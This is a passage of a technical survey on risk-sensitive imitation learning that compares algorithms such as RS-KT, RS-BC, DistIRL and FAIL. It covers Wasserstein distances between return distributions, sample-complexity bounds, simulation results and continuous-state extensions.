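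Some policy in the class has exactly the expert's distribution of rounded returns, so if the recorded distribution is within w of that one, the policy that RS-KT finds is again within 2w of it. Rounding adds at most Hθ/2 for the expert and the same for the imitator, so the total error is at most 2w + Hθ. The paper's proof is longer and gives 7Hθ/2 for the rounding part. With the shorter proof, θ = ε/(2H) is enough, so the linear program can be 3.5 times smaller for the same guarantee.

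N doesn't depend on the number of states S because RS-KT only has to match the expert's returns under one known reward, and it may do so with quite different behaviour. According to Lazzati and Metelli, ordinary imitation requires a number of demonstrations proportional to S even when the transition probabilities are known. It depends on S because it has to work for every reward, so it must match the expert's behaviour throughout the state space.

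The number of states does affect the computation, because the linear program has roughly SAH · H/θ variables. For 300 states, 5 actions, 5 steps and θ = 0.05, that is about 750,000.

Using only the returns also discards information. In the two-route problem, suppose the expert always takes the risky route and the coin lands heads in 52 of 100 demonstrations. RS-BC counts 100 choices of the risky route and copies them exactly. RS-KT uses only the record of returns, which is 52% tens and 48% zeros. Always taking the risky route gives a return distribution at a distance of 0.2 from this record, but so does taking the safe route 4% of the time, and the program may return either policy. Chance in the coin flips can therefore change the learner's actions, even though the demonstrations show that the expert took the risky route every time.

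### A guarantee for every Lipschitz utility

By the duality from the section on Lipschitz continuity, a Wasserstein distance of at most ε means that expected utilities differ by at most Lε for every L-Lipschitz utility. To bring this down to a chosen gap Δ, one runs either algorithm with ε = Δ/L. RS-KT then needs

N = 8L²H² ln(2/δ)/Δ²

demonstrations. For RS-BC, the order of N becomes

L³ S H⁶ ln(1/δ) · (A + ln(1/δ)) / Δ³.

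With probability at least 1 − δ, the same policy satisfies the bound for all these utilities at once.

With H = 10, Δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, RS-KT needs 47,218 demonstrations for L = 2. By the same inequality, estimating the expert's expected utility to the same accuracy needs only 2,952. Rounding takes up half of the permitted error in RS-KT, and the sampling error counts twice, so the estimate has to be four times as accurate, which requires 16 times as many demonstrations. If the rewards already lie on the grid, rounding adds no error and 11,805 demonstrations are enough.

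For increasing utilities, one can do better with a variant of the linear program that isn't in the paper. It minimises only the area where the imitator's cumulative distribution function is above the recorded one, rather than the whole area between the two curves. The variant drops the constraint −t(g) ≤ x(g) but keeps t(g) at zero or above, so it doesn't penalise the imitator for returns higher than the expert's.

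Let A(P, Q) be the area where P's cumulative distribution function lies above Q's. Leaving rounding aside, the new program finds a policy for which A(imitator, record) is at most A(expert, record), since it could have chosen the policy with the expert's returns. Therefore

A(imitator, expert) ≤ A(imitator, record) + A(record, expert) ≤ A(expert, record) + A(record, expert).

The last two areas add up to the Wasserstein distance w between the expert and the record. The shortfall is at most L · w, compared with 2L · w for the original program. With half of Δ again set aside for rounding, the number of demonstrations falls by a factor of four:

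| L | Matching in both directions | Penalising only lower returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,805 | 2,952 |
| 2 | 47,218 | 11,805 |
| 10 | 1,180,442 | 295,111 |

In the three-step problem, the new objective is (1 − u)/2. Any policy with u = 1 minimises it, whatever the value of v, so the expert's policy and the policy that always picks 1 are equally good. Choosing the tied policy with the highest mean return would select the one that always picks 1.

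This variant is attractive if the reward is complete. If the expert turned down higher returns for reasons that the reward omits, like the driver who avoided a road that passes a school, matching in both directions is safer. But that still matches only the returns, so RS-KT could send the car past the school if some mixture of routes gave the right distribution of returns. RS-BC is less likely to do this, because in familiar situations it takes only actions that the expert took there.

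### Simulations

Lazzati and Metelli tested both algorithms on 50 randomly generated problems per setting. For each problem and each number of demonstrations, they drew three datasets and averaged the Wasserstein distance between the expert's returns and the imitator's. In most settings, the expert's action probabilities depended on the whole history through randomly chosen weights.

The two baselines both return Markovian policies. Behaviour cloning (BC) doesn't use the transition probabilities. MIMIC-MD, an algorithm by Rajaraman and colleagues, uses them to match the expert's occupancy measure. The table shows average errors for problems with 2 states, 2 actions, 5 steps and θ = 0.05.

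| Demonstrations | RS-BC | RS-KT | BC | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.081 | 0.095 | 0.099 | 0.127 |
| 80 | 0.038 | 0.049 | 0.076 | 0.086 |
| 300 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.072 | 0.074 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.019 | 0.069 | 0.070 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.068 | 0.068 |

The Markovian baselines' error stops falling at about 0.07, as expected when the expert's behaviour depends on the past. This loss is modest here, since returns range from 0 to 5 and an error of 0.068 guarantees a gap of at most 0.68 even for L = 10. The difference is larger with 20 steps, where the average error after 10,000 demonstrations was 0.151 for BC and 0.012 for RS-BC.

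RS-KT did worse than RS-BC in every setting where they ran both, although it had more information about the environment. One reason is probably that RS-KT ignores the recorded actions, and another is rounding. When they chose rewards that already lay on the grid, RS-KT's error after 10,000 demonstrations fell from 0.011 to 0.004, the same as for RS-BC.

A coarser grid makes the effect of rounding clearer. The next table gives the errors after 10,000 demonstrations in different settings, with θ = 0.05 unless stated otherwise.

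| Setting | RS-BC | RS-KT | BC | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 states, 2 actions, 5 steps | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| The same with θ = 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| 50 states, 5 actions, 5 steps | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| 2 states, 2 actions, 20 steps | 0.012 | 0.041 | 0.151 | 0.150 |
| 2 states, 2 actions, 5 steps, Markovian expert | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

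With θ = 0.5, the error of RS-KT levelled off at 0.106, worse than that of behaviour cloning (RS-BC). Rewards of 0.24 and 0 now round to the same value, so the linear program may replace an action that gives one with an action that gives the other. RS-BC still copies the expert's action frequencies, and a coarse grid only removes some of its information about the past. The error of RS-KT is still far below 1.25, the most that rounding could change a five-step return.

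When the expert is Markovian, plain behaviour cloning (BC) performs best. Its average error after 20 demonstrations was 0.085, compared with 0.102 for RS-BC and 0.118 for RS-KT. Tracking the running total splits the data into more cases without any benefit. The difference between BC and RS-BC had almost vanished by 10,000 demonstrations, so tracking the total unnecessarily does little harm when data is plentiful.

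The theory predicts that RS-KT does best in large problems, and Lazzati and Metelli tested this with 300 states, 5 actions and 5 steps. To save time, they didn't solve the linear program and only measured the error of the recorded return distribution, which, as the previous section showed, falls to 0.008 after 10,000 demonstrations. Ignoring rounding, RS-KT's error would be at most twice that. RS-BC's error fell only from 0.169 after 20 demonstrations to 0.166 after 10,000, and BC's was 0.174.

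This supports the theorem, but a shortage of data may not be the only reason behaviour cloning does poorly. With 300 states, 10,000 demonstrations give an average of 33 visits per state at each step. With 50 states, 1,000 demonstrations gave only 20 visits, yet the error of BC had already fallen from 0.104 to 0.024. Perhaps the expert's choices depend more strongly on the past in the larger problems, since the random weights multiply the numbers of the states visited. That would limit BC but not RS-BC, which would instead be limited by having too many combinations of state and total.

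None of the simulated experts maximises a utility, and none of the data come from people, so the results measure how well the algorithms match returns, not how well they capture anyone's attitude to risk. The problems are also tiny compared with controlling a robot arm, which has 64 million states if each of its six joints can take 20 positions. RS-KT would need the same number of demonstrations for the arm, but the linear program would have at least one variable for each state, action and step, even with a single running total.

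## Imitating when the reward is unknown as well

RS-KT needs the whole reward function, and RS-BC needs at least the rewards along the demonstrations. A learner that has neither can try to match the expert's returns under every possible reward. Let W_r(π) be the Wasserstein distance between the return distributions of the expert and of π when the reward is r. Lazzati and Metelli state the robust problem as

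min_π max_r W_r(π),

where r ranges over all functions of state, action and step with values between 0 and 1, and π may depend on the history. If the maximum is at most ε, the expert's and the imitator's expected utilities differ by at most Lε for every such reward combined with every L-Lipschitz utility.

This removes a weakness of RS-KT. If the returns of two routes match, RS-KT may send the car past a school that the expert avoids. The class also contains a reward that gives 1 for each step on the expert's road and 0 for each step past the school, so the expert's road returns 10 and the school route returns 0. An imitator with a small worst-case distance therefore has to take the expert's road nearly every time.

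Achieving a distance of exactly zero is impractical. Some rewards give every trajectory its own return, as in the earlier construction with powers of ten, so a perfect match under all rewards requires copying the expert's whole distribution over trajectories. With 11 states and 10 steps, almost a billion demonstrations can be too few for that. Achieving a small positive distance takes far fewer demonstrations.

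### Estimating the returns under every reward

For any given reward, the learner can round it to a grid, add it up along each demonstration and record how often each return occurs. Theorem 5.1 states that on the order of

SAH³ ln(1/δ)/ε²

demonstrations, up to further logarithms, are enough for this record to be within ε of the expert's true return distribution under all rewards at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The expert may use any history-dependent policy, and the learner needn't know the transition probabilities.

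The proof reduces the infinite class to a finite one. With grid spacing ε/H, rounding moves each return by at most ε/2. There are SAH combinations of state, action and step, and each can take 1 + H/ε values, so only (1 + H/ε)^(SAH) different rewards remain. For each of them, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error of the record. Dividing the failure probability among all of them gives

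N = (2H²/ε²) · [SAH · ln(1 + H/ε) + ln(2/δ)].

With 11 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, there are about 10²⁹¹ rounded rewards, but N is only about 539,000. For a single reward fixed in advance, N would be 2,952.

There is also a geometric explanation that isn't in the paper. A trajectory can be written as a list of SAH zeros and ones that marks which state and action occurred at each step. Its return is the sum of these entries weighted by the rewards, so the trajectories with a return of at most x all lie on one side of a flat boundary. Flat boundaries in SAH dimensions can divide N points in roughly N^(SAH) ways, far fewer than the 2^N possible ways when N is large. Standard results on uniform convergence then give the order SAH³/ε² without any grid. In the example that needs a billion demonstrations, the expert's last action depends arbitrarily on the whole sequence of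 states. In general, no flat boundary separates the trajectories that obey such a rule from those that break it, so the distance can be small even if the imitator hasn't learned the rule.

### From the estimate to a policy

Theorem 5.2 assumes a computational oracle that takes the demonstrations and the transition probabilities and solves a minimax problem exactly. Among all history-dependent policies, the oracle returns one that minimizes the largest distance from the demonstrations over all rewards. By the same argument as for RS-KT, this policy is within 2ε of the expert under every reward.

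For a gap of at most 0.5 under every reward and every 2-Lipschitz utility, ε must be 0.125. In the example with 11 states, the formula then gives about 12.4 million demonstrations, compared with 47,218 for RS-KT when the reward is known.

The paper gives no efficient algorithm for the oracle's task, which is hard for two reasons. Without knowing the reward, the learner can't compute a running total, so it has to search policies that depend on the entire history. This search is a convex problem when written in terms of trajectory probabilities, but it has over a trillion unknowns in the example. Finding the worst reward for a given policy is also difficult because it isn't a concave maximisation. A reward for turning left and the opposite reward, for turning right, may each distinguish the policy from the expert, but their average is the same for either turn and so can't distinguish them.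 Lazzati and Metelli suggest searching a smaller set of policies, which introduces some error if the set contains no good match.

If the expert is Markovian, the learner needs no oracle. Behaviour cloning approximates the expert's distribution over whole trajectories, and therefore its returns under any reward. Adapting the counting argument for RS-BC, with one case per state and step, suggests that SAH⁴/ε² demonstrations are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The same approach works if the expert's memory is a small summary that the learner can compute. But an expert who maximises expected utility typically remembers the running total of its reward, which the learner can't compute because it doesn't know the reward.

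### A short list of candidate rewards

The problem is easier if the true reward is one of d known candidates. The imitator then keeps a running total for each candidate and copies the expert's action frequencies given the state and all d totals. By the same induction as for a single reward, it matches the expert's return distribution under every candidate, so it does not need to know which one is true.

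With rounding, the version of RS-KT for this setting needs

N = 8H² ln(2d/δ)/ε²

demonstrations. The table uses H = 10, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, with the grid spacing of 0.0125 that the theorem prescribes.

| Candidate rewards | Demonstrations | Possible combinations of totals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,805 | 801 |
| 2 | 14,023 | about 642,000 |
| 3 | 15,320 | about 514 million |
| 10 | 19,173 | about 10²⁹ |

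The data requirement barely grows, but the linear program has variables for every combination of totals and soon becomes too large to solve. The RS-BC version avoids the linear program but needs data on what the expert does in each combination. Its bound on the number of demonstrations grows by a factor of about H²/ε, here 200, for each extra candidate.

### Rewards built from known features

Lazzati and Metelli also sketch an extension to rewards that are weighted sums of d known features, with unknown weights. Abbeel and Ng needed to match only the average total of each feature. To match return distributions, the imitator must also reproduce how the totals vary together, so it chooses actions given the state and all d feature totals so far. If the weights are the same at every step, the return is a weighted sum of the final totals, and the argument for a finite list still applies.

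However, the claim fails if the weights change from step to step, which the sketch allows. In a counterexample with one state, three steps and a single feature equal to the action (0 or 1), the expert plays 1, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 0 with equal probability. After two steps the feature total is always 1, so the imitator can't tell the two sequences apart and chooses its last action at random. With weights 1, 0 and 1, the expert's return is 0 or 2 with equal probability, while the imitator's is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. The distance between the two return distributions is 0.5, and more data would not reduce it.

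This version of RS-KT can fail even with constant weights, because it matches the distribution of each feature's total separately. Suppose four routes score (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0) for comfort and speed, and the expert tosses a coin between the first two. A coin toss between the last two gives each feature the same distribution, so the program may return it. With weights of ½ and ½, the expert's return is always ½, while the imitator's is 0 or 1. One fix is to treat a fine grid of weight vectors as a finite list of rewards, while still storing only the d feature totals. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, but the number of demonstrations needed depends only on the logarithm of the grid size.

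### Matching the mean and one tail measure

Earlier methods for unknown rewards had weaker requirements. In 2018, Lacotte and colleagues extended generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) to risk-sensitive GAIL. As Lazzati and Metelli describe its objective, the imitator's CVaR at one chosen level must be at least the expert's under every reward. Subject to this constraint, the method minimises the worst shortfall in expected return, with credit for any surplus in CVaR.

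Return distributions can have the same mean and CVaR but still differ substantially. For example, suppose an expert gets a return of 2 in 5% of episodes and 6 in the rest, while an imitator gets 2 in 52.5% and 10 in the rest. Both have a mean of 5.8 and a CVaR of 2 at the 5% level, but the Wasserstein distance between their return distributions is 3.8. Under the concave utility 2G − G²/10, where G is the return, the expert's expected utility is 8.16 and the imitator's is 6.64.

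The algorithm also outputs only Markovian policies, which may not be able to satisfy the constraint. In the earlier three-step problem, the expert compensates for the coin toss and always gets a return of 1. For any CVaR level up to one half, a Markovian imitator must therefore never get a return of 0, so it must always pick the reward of 1 in the last step. But the class also contains the reward function with 0 and 1 swapped in the last two steps. The expert still always gets a return of 1 under that function, and the constraint requires the opposite choice in the last step, so no Markovian policy satisfies it for both reward functions.

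### Inferring a distribution of rewards

Wu and colleagues' method, DistIRL, infers a reward and trains a policy on it. The reward is random, so the same action in the same state can yield different rewards. The algorithm alternates between a reward step and a policy step. The reward step reduces violations of stochastic dominance, measured by the area where the expert's cumulative distribution function is above the learner's, and penalises departures from a prior. Under the same objective, the policy step should maximise this area, but Wu and colleagues consider that intractable and instead maximise one fixed risk measure, by default the CVaR of the worst 5% of returns.

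With this substitution, the method no longer covers every risk attitude. They prove that one return distribution dominates another if it is at least as good under every distortion risk measure (a weighted average of the quantiles, such as CVaR). Optimising a single measure doesn't guarantee dominance. Their tests suggest that the choice of measure matters little as long as it isn't too far from the expert's risk preference, so the user has to know that preference roughly. Their convergence theorem shows that the gradient of the reward objective becomes small, but doesn't bound the imitator's shortfall.

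The objective as written also has an uninformative solution. If every state and action has the same reward distribution, the expert and the learner have the same return distribution whatever they do, so there is no violation. The standard normal prior is such a reward, so the penalty doesn't exclude it. The useful results below therefore probably depend on the alternating updates, which don't solve the reward step completely. Wu and colleagues say they don't claim to recover a unique true reward.

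DistIRL learned from ten demonstrations by a risk-averse agent in a 5 × 5 grid with two goals, one with a reliable reward and one whose reward had a variance of 1. Nine of the demonstrations went to the reliable goal. DistIRL found both goals and detected that one reward varied, while a Bayesian method that matches only means missed the variance. In 159 recordings of mouse behaviour, the inferred average rewards had a correlation of about 0.3 with measured dopamine.

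The largest tests used simulated robots with occasional penalties. The running robot HalfCheetah, for example, had a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step when it exceeded a speed limit. Each method had ten demonstrations from a risk-averse expert. The table gives average scores over five runs.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistIRL | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
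| Behaviour cloning | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
| ValueDICE | 1,259 | 260 | 798 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 826 | 192 | 240 |
| Expert | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |

ValueDICE and Offline ML-IRL both work with expected returns, and Offline ML-IRL relied on a transition model that its developers had trained on risk-neutral data. The comparison favours DistIRL in one respect, because the experts had learned with a CVaR objective, the kind of risk measure DistIRL uses by default. With ordinary deterministic rewards, DistIRL had the best scores on Hopper and Walker2d, but on HalfCheetah it scored 7,779 and Offline ML-IRL scored 11,231. When DistIRL was given as much data as Offline ML-IRL, it reached 11,239.

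These are average scores, so they show little about whether the policies reproduce the expert's risks. Wu and colleagues also used 200 trajectories to compare return distributions on HalfCheetah and found that DistIRL's was closer to the expert's than the Bayesian method's was. They report no bound that holds for other rewards or utilities.

### When matching is the wrong goal

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) argues against matching the demonstrator at all. In its simplest setting, the learner sees questions, each paired with one correct answer, and must then answer new questions, which may have many correct answers. The true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and it belongs to a known finite class ℛ.

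The paper's algorithm gives every candidate reward a starting weight of 1. For each question, it chooses the answer that is correct under the candidates with the largest total weight. After seeing the demonstrated answer, it deletes the candidates under which that answer is wrong, then doubles the weight of the remaining candidates under which its own answer is wrong. The candidates under which its own answer is correct had at least as much total weight as those under which the demonstrated answer is correct, so the doubling adds no more weight than the deletion removes. The total weight therefore never exceeds its starting value of |ℛ|. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true reward, so the algorithm makes at most log₂|ℛ| mistakes. With 1,000 candidates, that is at most nine mistakes, however many answers there are.

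If ℛ contains only one reward, the limit is zero, so the learner needs no demonstrations. But the demonstrator may prefer different correct answers on every question, and if new questions keep coming, no dataset shows enough of those preferences for the learner to match them.

Trying to match the demonstrator can also do harm. Suppose the demonstrator always gives the same answer to one question. Under the true reward, 101 answers are correct, including this one. Under a rival reward, 100 answers are correct, but the demonstrator's answer is the only one of them that is also correct under the true reward. If the learner assumes that the demonstrator chooses uniformly among correct answers, maximum likelihood selects the rival, because it gives the demonstrator's answer a probability of 1/100 rather than 1/101. An imitator that then chooses uniformly from the rival's 100 answers is right 1%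 of the time. The paper proves that this kind of failure can persist at any sample size.

How much of this applies to Wasserstein matching depends on the class of rewards. With one known reward of 0 or 1 per question, the distance between two return distributions is the difference in accuracy. The imitator can therefore match a demonstrator who is always right by giving any correct answer to each question. But to match exactly a demonstrator who is right 70% of the time, the imitator must get 30% wrong. Penalising only returns lower than the demonstrator's avoids this. For a short list of candidate rewards, matching is still possible with a number of demonstrations that grows like ln d, if the learner knows how often each question occurs.

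The objection applies in full if the guarantee must hold for every possible reward. For any set of question–answer pairs, the class then includes a reward that is 1 on that set and 0 elsewhere. In a one-step problem, the largest Wasserstein distance therefore equals the total variation distance between the demonstrator's and the imitator's distributions of question–answer pairs. The bound in Theorem 5.1 becomes proportional to SA, the number of questions times the number of possible answers, which is too large to be useful when the answers are essays or computer programs.

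But the claim that a known reward makes demonstrations unnecessary assumes no uncertainty about the expert's attitude to risk. When the return is 0 or 1, this uncertainty doesn't matter, because every increasing utility favours the more accurate policy. In the two-route problem, a learner that knows the reward but not whether the utility is concave or convex still risks the loss of 1.25 from the earlier minimax example. If the expert always takes the same route, one demonstration is enough to avoid that loss.

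## Continuous states and Lipschitz reward functions

The number of demonstrations sufficient for every bounded reward grows with the number of states and actions. A car's position and speed vary continuously, so the formula gives infinity. A better proof would not remove this problem. Suppose the expert drives exactly in the middle of the lane and the imitator drives one centimetre to the left. Under a bounded reward that is 1 per step in the exact middle and 0 everywhere else, the expert's return is H and the imitator's is 0.

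Limiting the steepness helps here, as it did for utilities. Let dist(x, y) be a distance between two state–action pairs x and y. A reward r is L-Lipschitz if

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ L · dist(x, y)

for all x and y. If L is 0.5 per metre, driving one centimetre off-centre costs at most 0.005 per step, or 0.05 over ten steps.

### The worst gap as a transport distance

The gap in expected return is the sum, over the steps, of the expert's average reward minus the imitator's. Let W_h be the Wasserstein distance between their occupancy measures at step h, which is now the least average distance that probability has to travel through the space of states and actions. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, the largest gap that an L-Lipschitz reward can produce at step h is L · W_h. The reward may differ from step to step, so

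max over L-Lipschitz r of [J_r(π_E) − J_r(π)] = L · (W_1 + … + W_H).

(If rewards must also lie between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is still an upper bound. It stays exact if L times the largest distance between two pairs is at most 1.)

*Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues, 2019) derives the discounted version for finite spaces. A single distance between discounted occupancy measures replaces the sum, and the gap in value has a factor of 1/(1 − γ). *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses the same duality for the long-run average reward.

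These results cover only expected returns. In the earlier three-step problem, a Markovian imitator that tosses a coin for its last reward has the same occupancy measure as the expert, so every W_h is zero, but its return distribution is 0.5 away from the expert's.

To cover unknown utilities as well, one can compare whole trajectories, measuring the distance between two trajectories as the sum of the distances between their state–action pairs at each step. (This argument isn't taken from the papers.) If the rewards are L_r-Lipschitz, the returns of two trajectories differ by at most L_r times this distance, so an L_U-Lipschitz utility changes by at most L_U · L_r times the distance. The gap in expected utility is therefore at most L_U · L_r times the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of trajectories, for all such rewards and utilities at once. The drawback is that a trajectory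 has H times as many coordinates as a single state–action pair.

### Which states count as similar

Unlike returns, which are numbers, states have no natural distance between them. Even switching from metres per second to kilometres per hour makes differences in speed count 3.6 times as much, which changes the class of L-Lipschitz rewards.

Suppose two positions 10 centimetres apart lie on either side of a kerb, and crossing it lowers the expert's reward by one unit. With ordinary distance, this reward needs L = 10 per metre instead of 0.5, so the guarantee becomes 20 times weaker everywhere, even though the reward jumps only at the kerb. A metric that counts crossing the kerb as an extra two metres covers the same reward with L = 0.5, but choosing that metric requires knowing about the kerb.

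*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) divides each coordinate by its standard deviation in the demonstrations. This removes the dependence on units, but it heavily weights any coordinate that the expert holds nearly constant, whether or not the expert cares about it. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) compares pairs of successive states and measures distance in a learned latent space. If the metric comes from data, the data also determine which rewards the guarantee covers, and that set of rewards may be hard to describe to anyone who relies on the guarantee.

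### The price of many dimensions

For returns, the distance between the recorded and true distributions shrinks like 1/√N. In d > 2 dimensions, the usual rate is N^(−1/d). The table ignores constants.

| Samples N | d = 1 | d = 3 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Halving the error takes four times as many samples in one dimension and 1,024 times as many in ten.

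A volume argument explains why. Suppose the expert's state–action pairs are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, and measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. Draw N samples and put a small cube with sides of length (2N)^(−1/d) around each. Together the small cubes fill at most half of the large one. At least half of the expert's probability therefore lies more than ½(2N)^(−1/d) from every sample, and the Wasserstein distance is at least

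¼ · (2N)^(−1/d).

In ten dimensions this is 0.117 for a thousand samples and 0.059 for a million.

In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) ran tests on a simulated humanoid with 376 state coordinates and 17 action coordinates. If its behaviour filled all 393 dimensions, halving the error would take about 10^118 times as much data. It probably fills far fewer. The postures of a perfectly regular gait, for example, form a closed curve, which is one-dimensional however many coordinates describe each posture. The amount of data needed depends on the covering dimension, which is d if the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the space grows as (1/ε)^d. Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019) point out in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* that this dimension can be much smaller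 than the number of coordinates.

Successive states in one episode also resemble each other, so a thousand steps contain less information than a thousand independent samples. Chen and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the dependence between states decays exponentially with the time between them. Their error bound depends on the covering number of the reward class. For rewards that are weighted sums of q fixed features, the error falls roughly like √(q/M), where M is the total number of recorded steps divided by a factor that is larger when the dependence decays more slowly.

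Their theorem doesn't help with the class of all Lipschitz rewards, however. The logarithm of that class's covering number at scale ε grows like (1/ε)^d, and the theorem uses the scale 1/√M, so its bound is of order M^(d/4 − 1/2). This stops shrinking at d = 2 and grows with more data above that. (The calculation isn't in the paper, and other proofs do give N^(−1/d) for independent samples.)

None of this is a problem if the reward is known, because returns are single numbers even when the states have 376 coordinates. RS-KT would need the same number of demonstrations, but its linear program would still need a way to handle infinitely many states.

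### Learning from observations alone

Sun and colleagues prove a guarantee for a learner that sees the expert's observations but not its actions or rewards, and can practise in the environment. Their algorithm, Forward Adversarial Imitation Learning (FAIL), learns the policy one step at a time. At step h, it keeps the rules for earlier steps fixed and looks for a rule that leads to next observations resembling the expert's. An opponent chooses a function, called a discriminator, whose average differs most between the two sets of observations. The learner tries to make this largest difference small.

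The comparison fails if the opponent may use any bounded function. Sun and colleagues construct a two-step problem with a right policy and a wrong one. When there are very many possible observations and a modest number of samples, the expert's sample almost certainly shares no observation with either policy's sample, so the two policies look equally different from the expert.

Their Corollary 5.1 therefore restricts the opponent to bounded Lipschitz functions. Costs arise only at the last step and are at most 1, there are K actions, and the policy comes from a finite class Π. The learner falls short of the expert by at most order H²ε if the number of demonstrations is of the order of

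K · (LK)^d · log(|Π|/δ) / ε^(2+d),

up to further logarithms, where d is the covering dimension. It needs about H times as many practice episodes. FAIL never uses the cost, so the same policy works for every cost function that meets the Lipschitz condition.

With two actions, L = 1, ten steps and a target shortfall of 0.1, ε has to be 0.001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives 4 billion demonstrations in one dimension and about 2 × 10^39 in ten dimensions. With a finite list of discriminators, the number of demonstrations grows only as 1/ε², but the shortfall includes an extra term for how poorly the list represents the expert's expected future costs.

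The corollary also makes the strong assumption that when two observations in the environment are close, the distributions of what follows are close in total variation. Deterministic motion usually violates this, because two cars that start a centimetre apart typically end up in different places, and the total variation distance between two different certain outcomes is maximal. A simulated robot without random disturbances would typically fail the condition too.

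In FAIL's simulated experiments, the opponent used a kernel-based class of functions instead of all Lipschitz ones. FAIL clearly outperformed a version of GAIL that was also trained without the expert's actions on two reaching tasks that give a reward only for success, but the comparison was mixed on tasks with a reward at every step.

### Small errors in continuous actions

Behaviour cloning has a similar problem with continuous actions. If the expert steers at 10 degrees and the imitator at 10.01, the total variation distance between their actions is 1, so older bounds based on it say nothing useful. Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, use the Wasserstein distance between the two action distributions instead. Let Q(s, a) be the imitator's expected discounted return after taking action a in state s and then following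 its own policy. If Q is L_Q-Lipschitz, their Theorem 3 states that

J(π_E) − J(π_I) ≤ L_Q/(1 − γ) · E[W(π_E(·|s), π_I(·|s))],

where π_I is the imitator's policy and the average is over the states that the expert visits. For deterministic policies, a mean squared error of ε² in the actions therefore leads to a shortfall of at most L_Q · ε/(1 − γ).

The assumption that Q is Lipschitz is hard to justify. The known proof requires not only that the reward, the dynamics and the policy be Lipschitz, but also that γL_p(1 + L_π) < 1, where L_p and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. Maran and colleagues consider this condition unrealistic, since γ is usually close to 1 and an L_p below 1 would make different states converge whenever the agent performs the same actions in them.

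They also show that Q can fail to be Lipschitz without it. Their example has one action and states between −1 and 1. Each step multiplies the state by 1.15, capped at −1 and 1, and the reward equals the state. An agent that starts at 0 stays there and earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts at 0.001 reaches 1 after 50 steps and earns a discounted return of about 0.18, which is 180 times the difference in starting points. An agent that starts at 0.00001 earns about 0.0063, or 630 times the difference. The ratio grows without limit as the starting points get closer, because the gap between the states grows faster than discounting shrinks its value.

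By their Theorem 4, even with Lipschitz rewards, dynamics and policies, no constant multiple of the average Wasserstein distance bounds the shortfall in general. What survives is a weaker bound proportional to ε^α, for any α below both 1 and

−log γ / log(L_p(1 + L_π)).

In the example, the formula gives 0.75 for this limit, although the paper prints 0.72. The limit can be far smaller. With γ = 0.99, L_p = 1.5 and L_π = 1, α must be below 0.01, and making the actions a hundred times more accurate lowers the bound by only about 4%.

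Adding noise to the actions avoids the problem. If random noise changes every action slightly before it takes effect, the value of an intended action is an average over nearby actions, which turns a jump into a slope. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and rewards of size at most R, Theorem 8 implies that

J(noisy expert) − J(noisy imitator) ≤ R/(σ(1 − γ)²) · E[W(π_E(·|s), π_I(·|s))],

with no assumption about the smoothness of the environment. For R = 1, γ = 0.9, σ = 0.1 and an average action error of 0.001, the bound is 1, on a scale where the largest possible return is 10.

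The guarantee compares the imitator with the noisy expert, who may do worse than the original one. Maran and colleagues measured this loss by adding noise to experts trained with three algorithms on each of three simulated tasks. In at least seven of the nine cases, performance didn't drop much even when the standard deviation of the noise was close to half the width of the allowed action range. That is encouraging for tasks like balancing a pendulum, but I expect less tolerance for noise where a single bad action can end the episode.

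### Critics and greedy transport

Practical algorithms for high-dimensional problems approximate the worst Lipschitz reward. Most train a neural network, the critic, to give high values to the expert's state–action pairs and low values to the imitator's. They alternate between training the critic and training the policy, using the critic's output as the policy's reward.

There are several ways to keep the critic from becoming too steep. Weight clipping forces every weight in the network into a fixed interval. This does limit the Lipschitz constant, but the limit depends on the interval and the size of the network, and clipping can make training difficult. A gradient penalty adds

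λ · E[(‖∇r(x)‖ − 1)²]

to the critic's loss, which pushes the slope towards 1. The average usually runs over random points on lines between the expert's data and the imitator's, so nothing controls the slope elsewhere. Xiao and colleagues instead penalise pairs of points whose difference in reward exceeds their distance.

The critic's estimate of the worst gap can be too low or too high. A 1-Lipschitz network can only underestimate the distance between the two samples, because it represents only some of the functions in the class and training may not find the best of those. A network whose slope exceeds 1 somewhere can overestimate the distance. So a small estimate at the end of training doesn't establish that the imitator is close to the expert under every Lipschitz reward.

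Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning avoids the critic by constructing a transport plan directly. Whenever the agent visits a state–action pair, the algorithm matches it to the nearest unused demonstrated pair and gives a higher reward for a shorter distance. The Wasserstein distance between the episode and the demonstrations is the smallest total distance over all complete plans, so the total for this plan is an upper bound on it.

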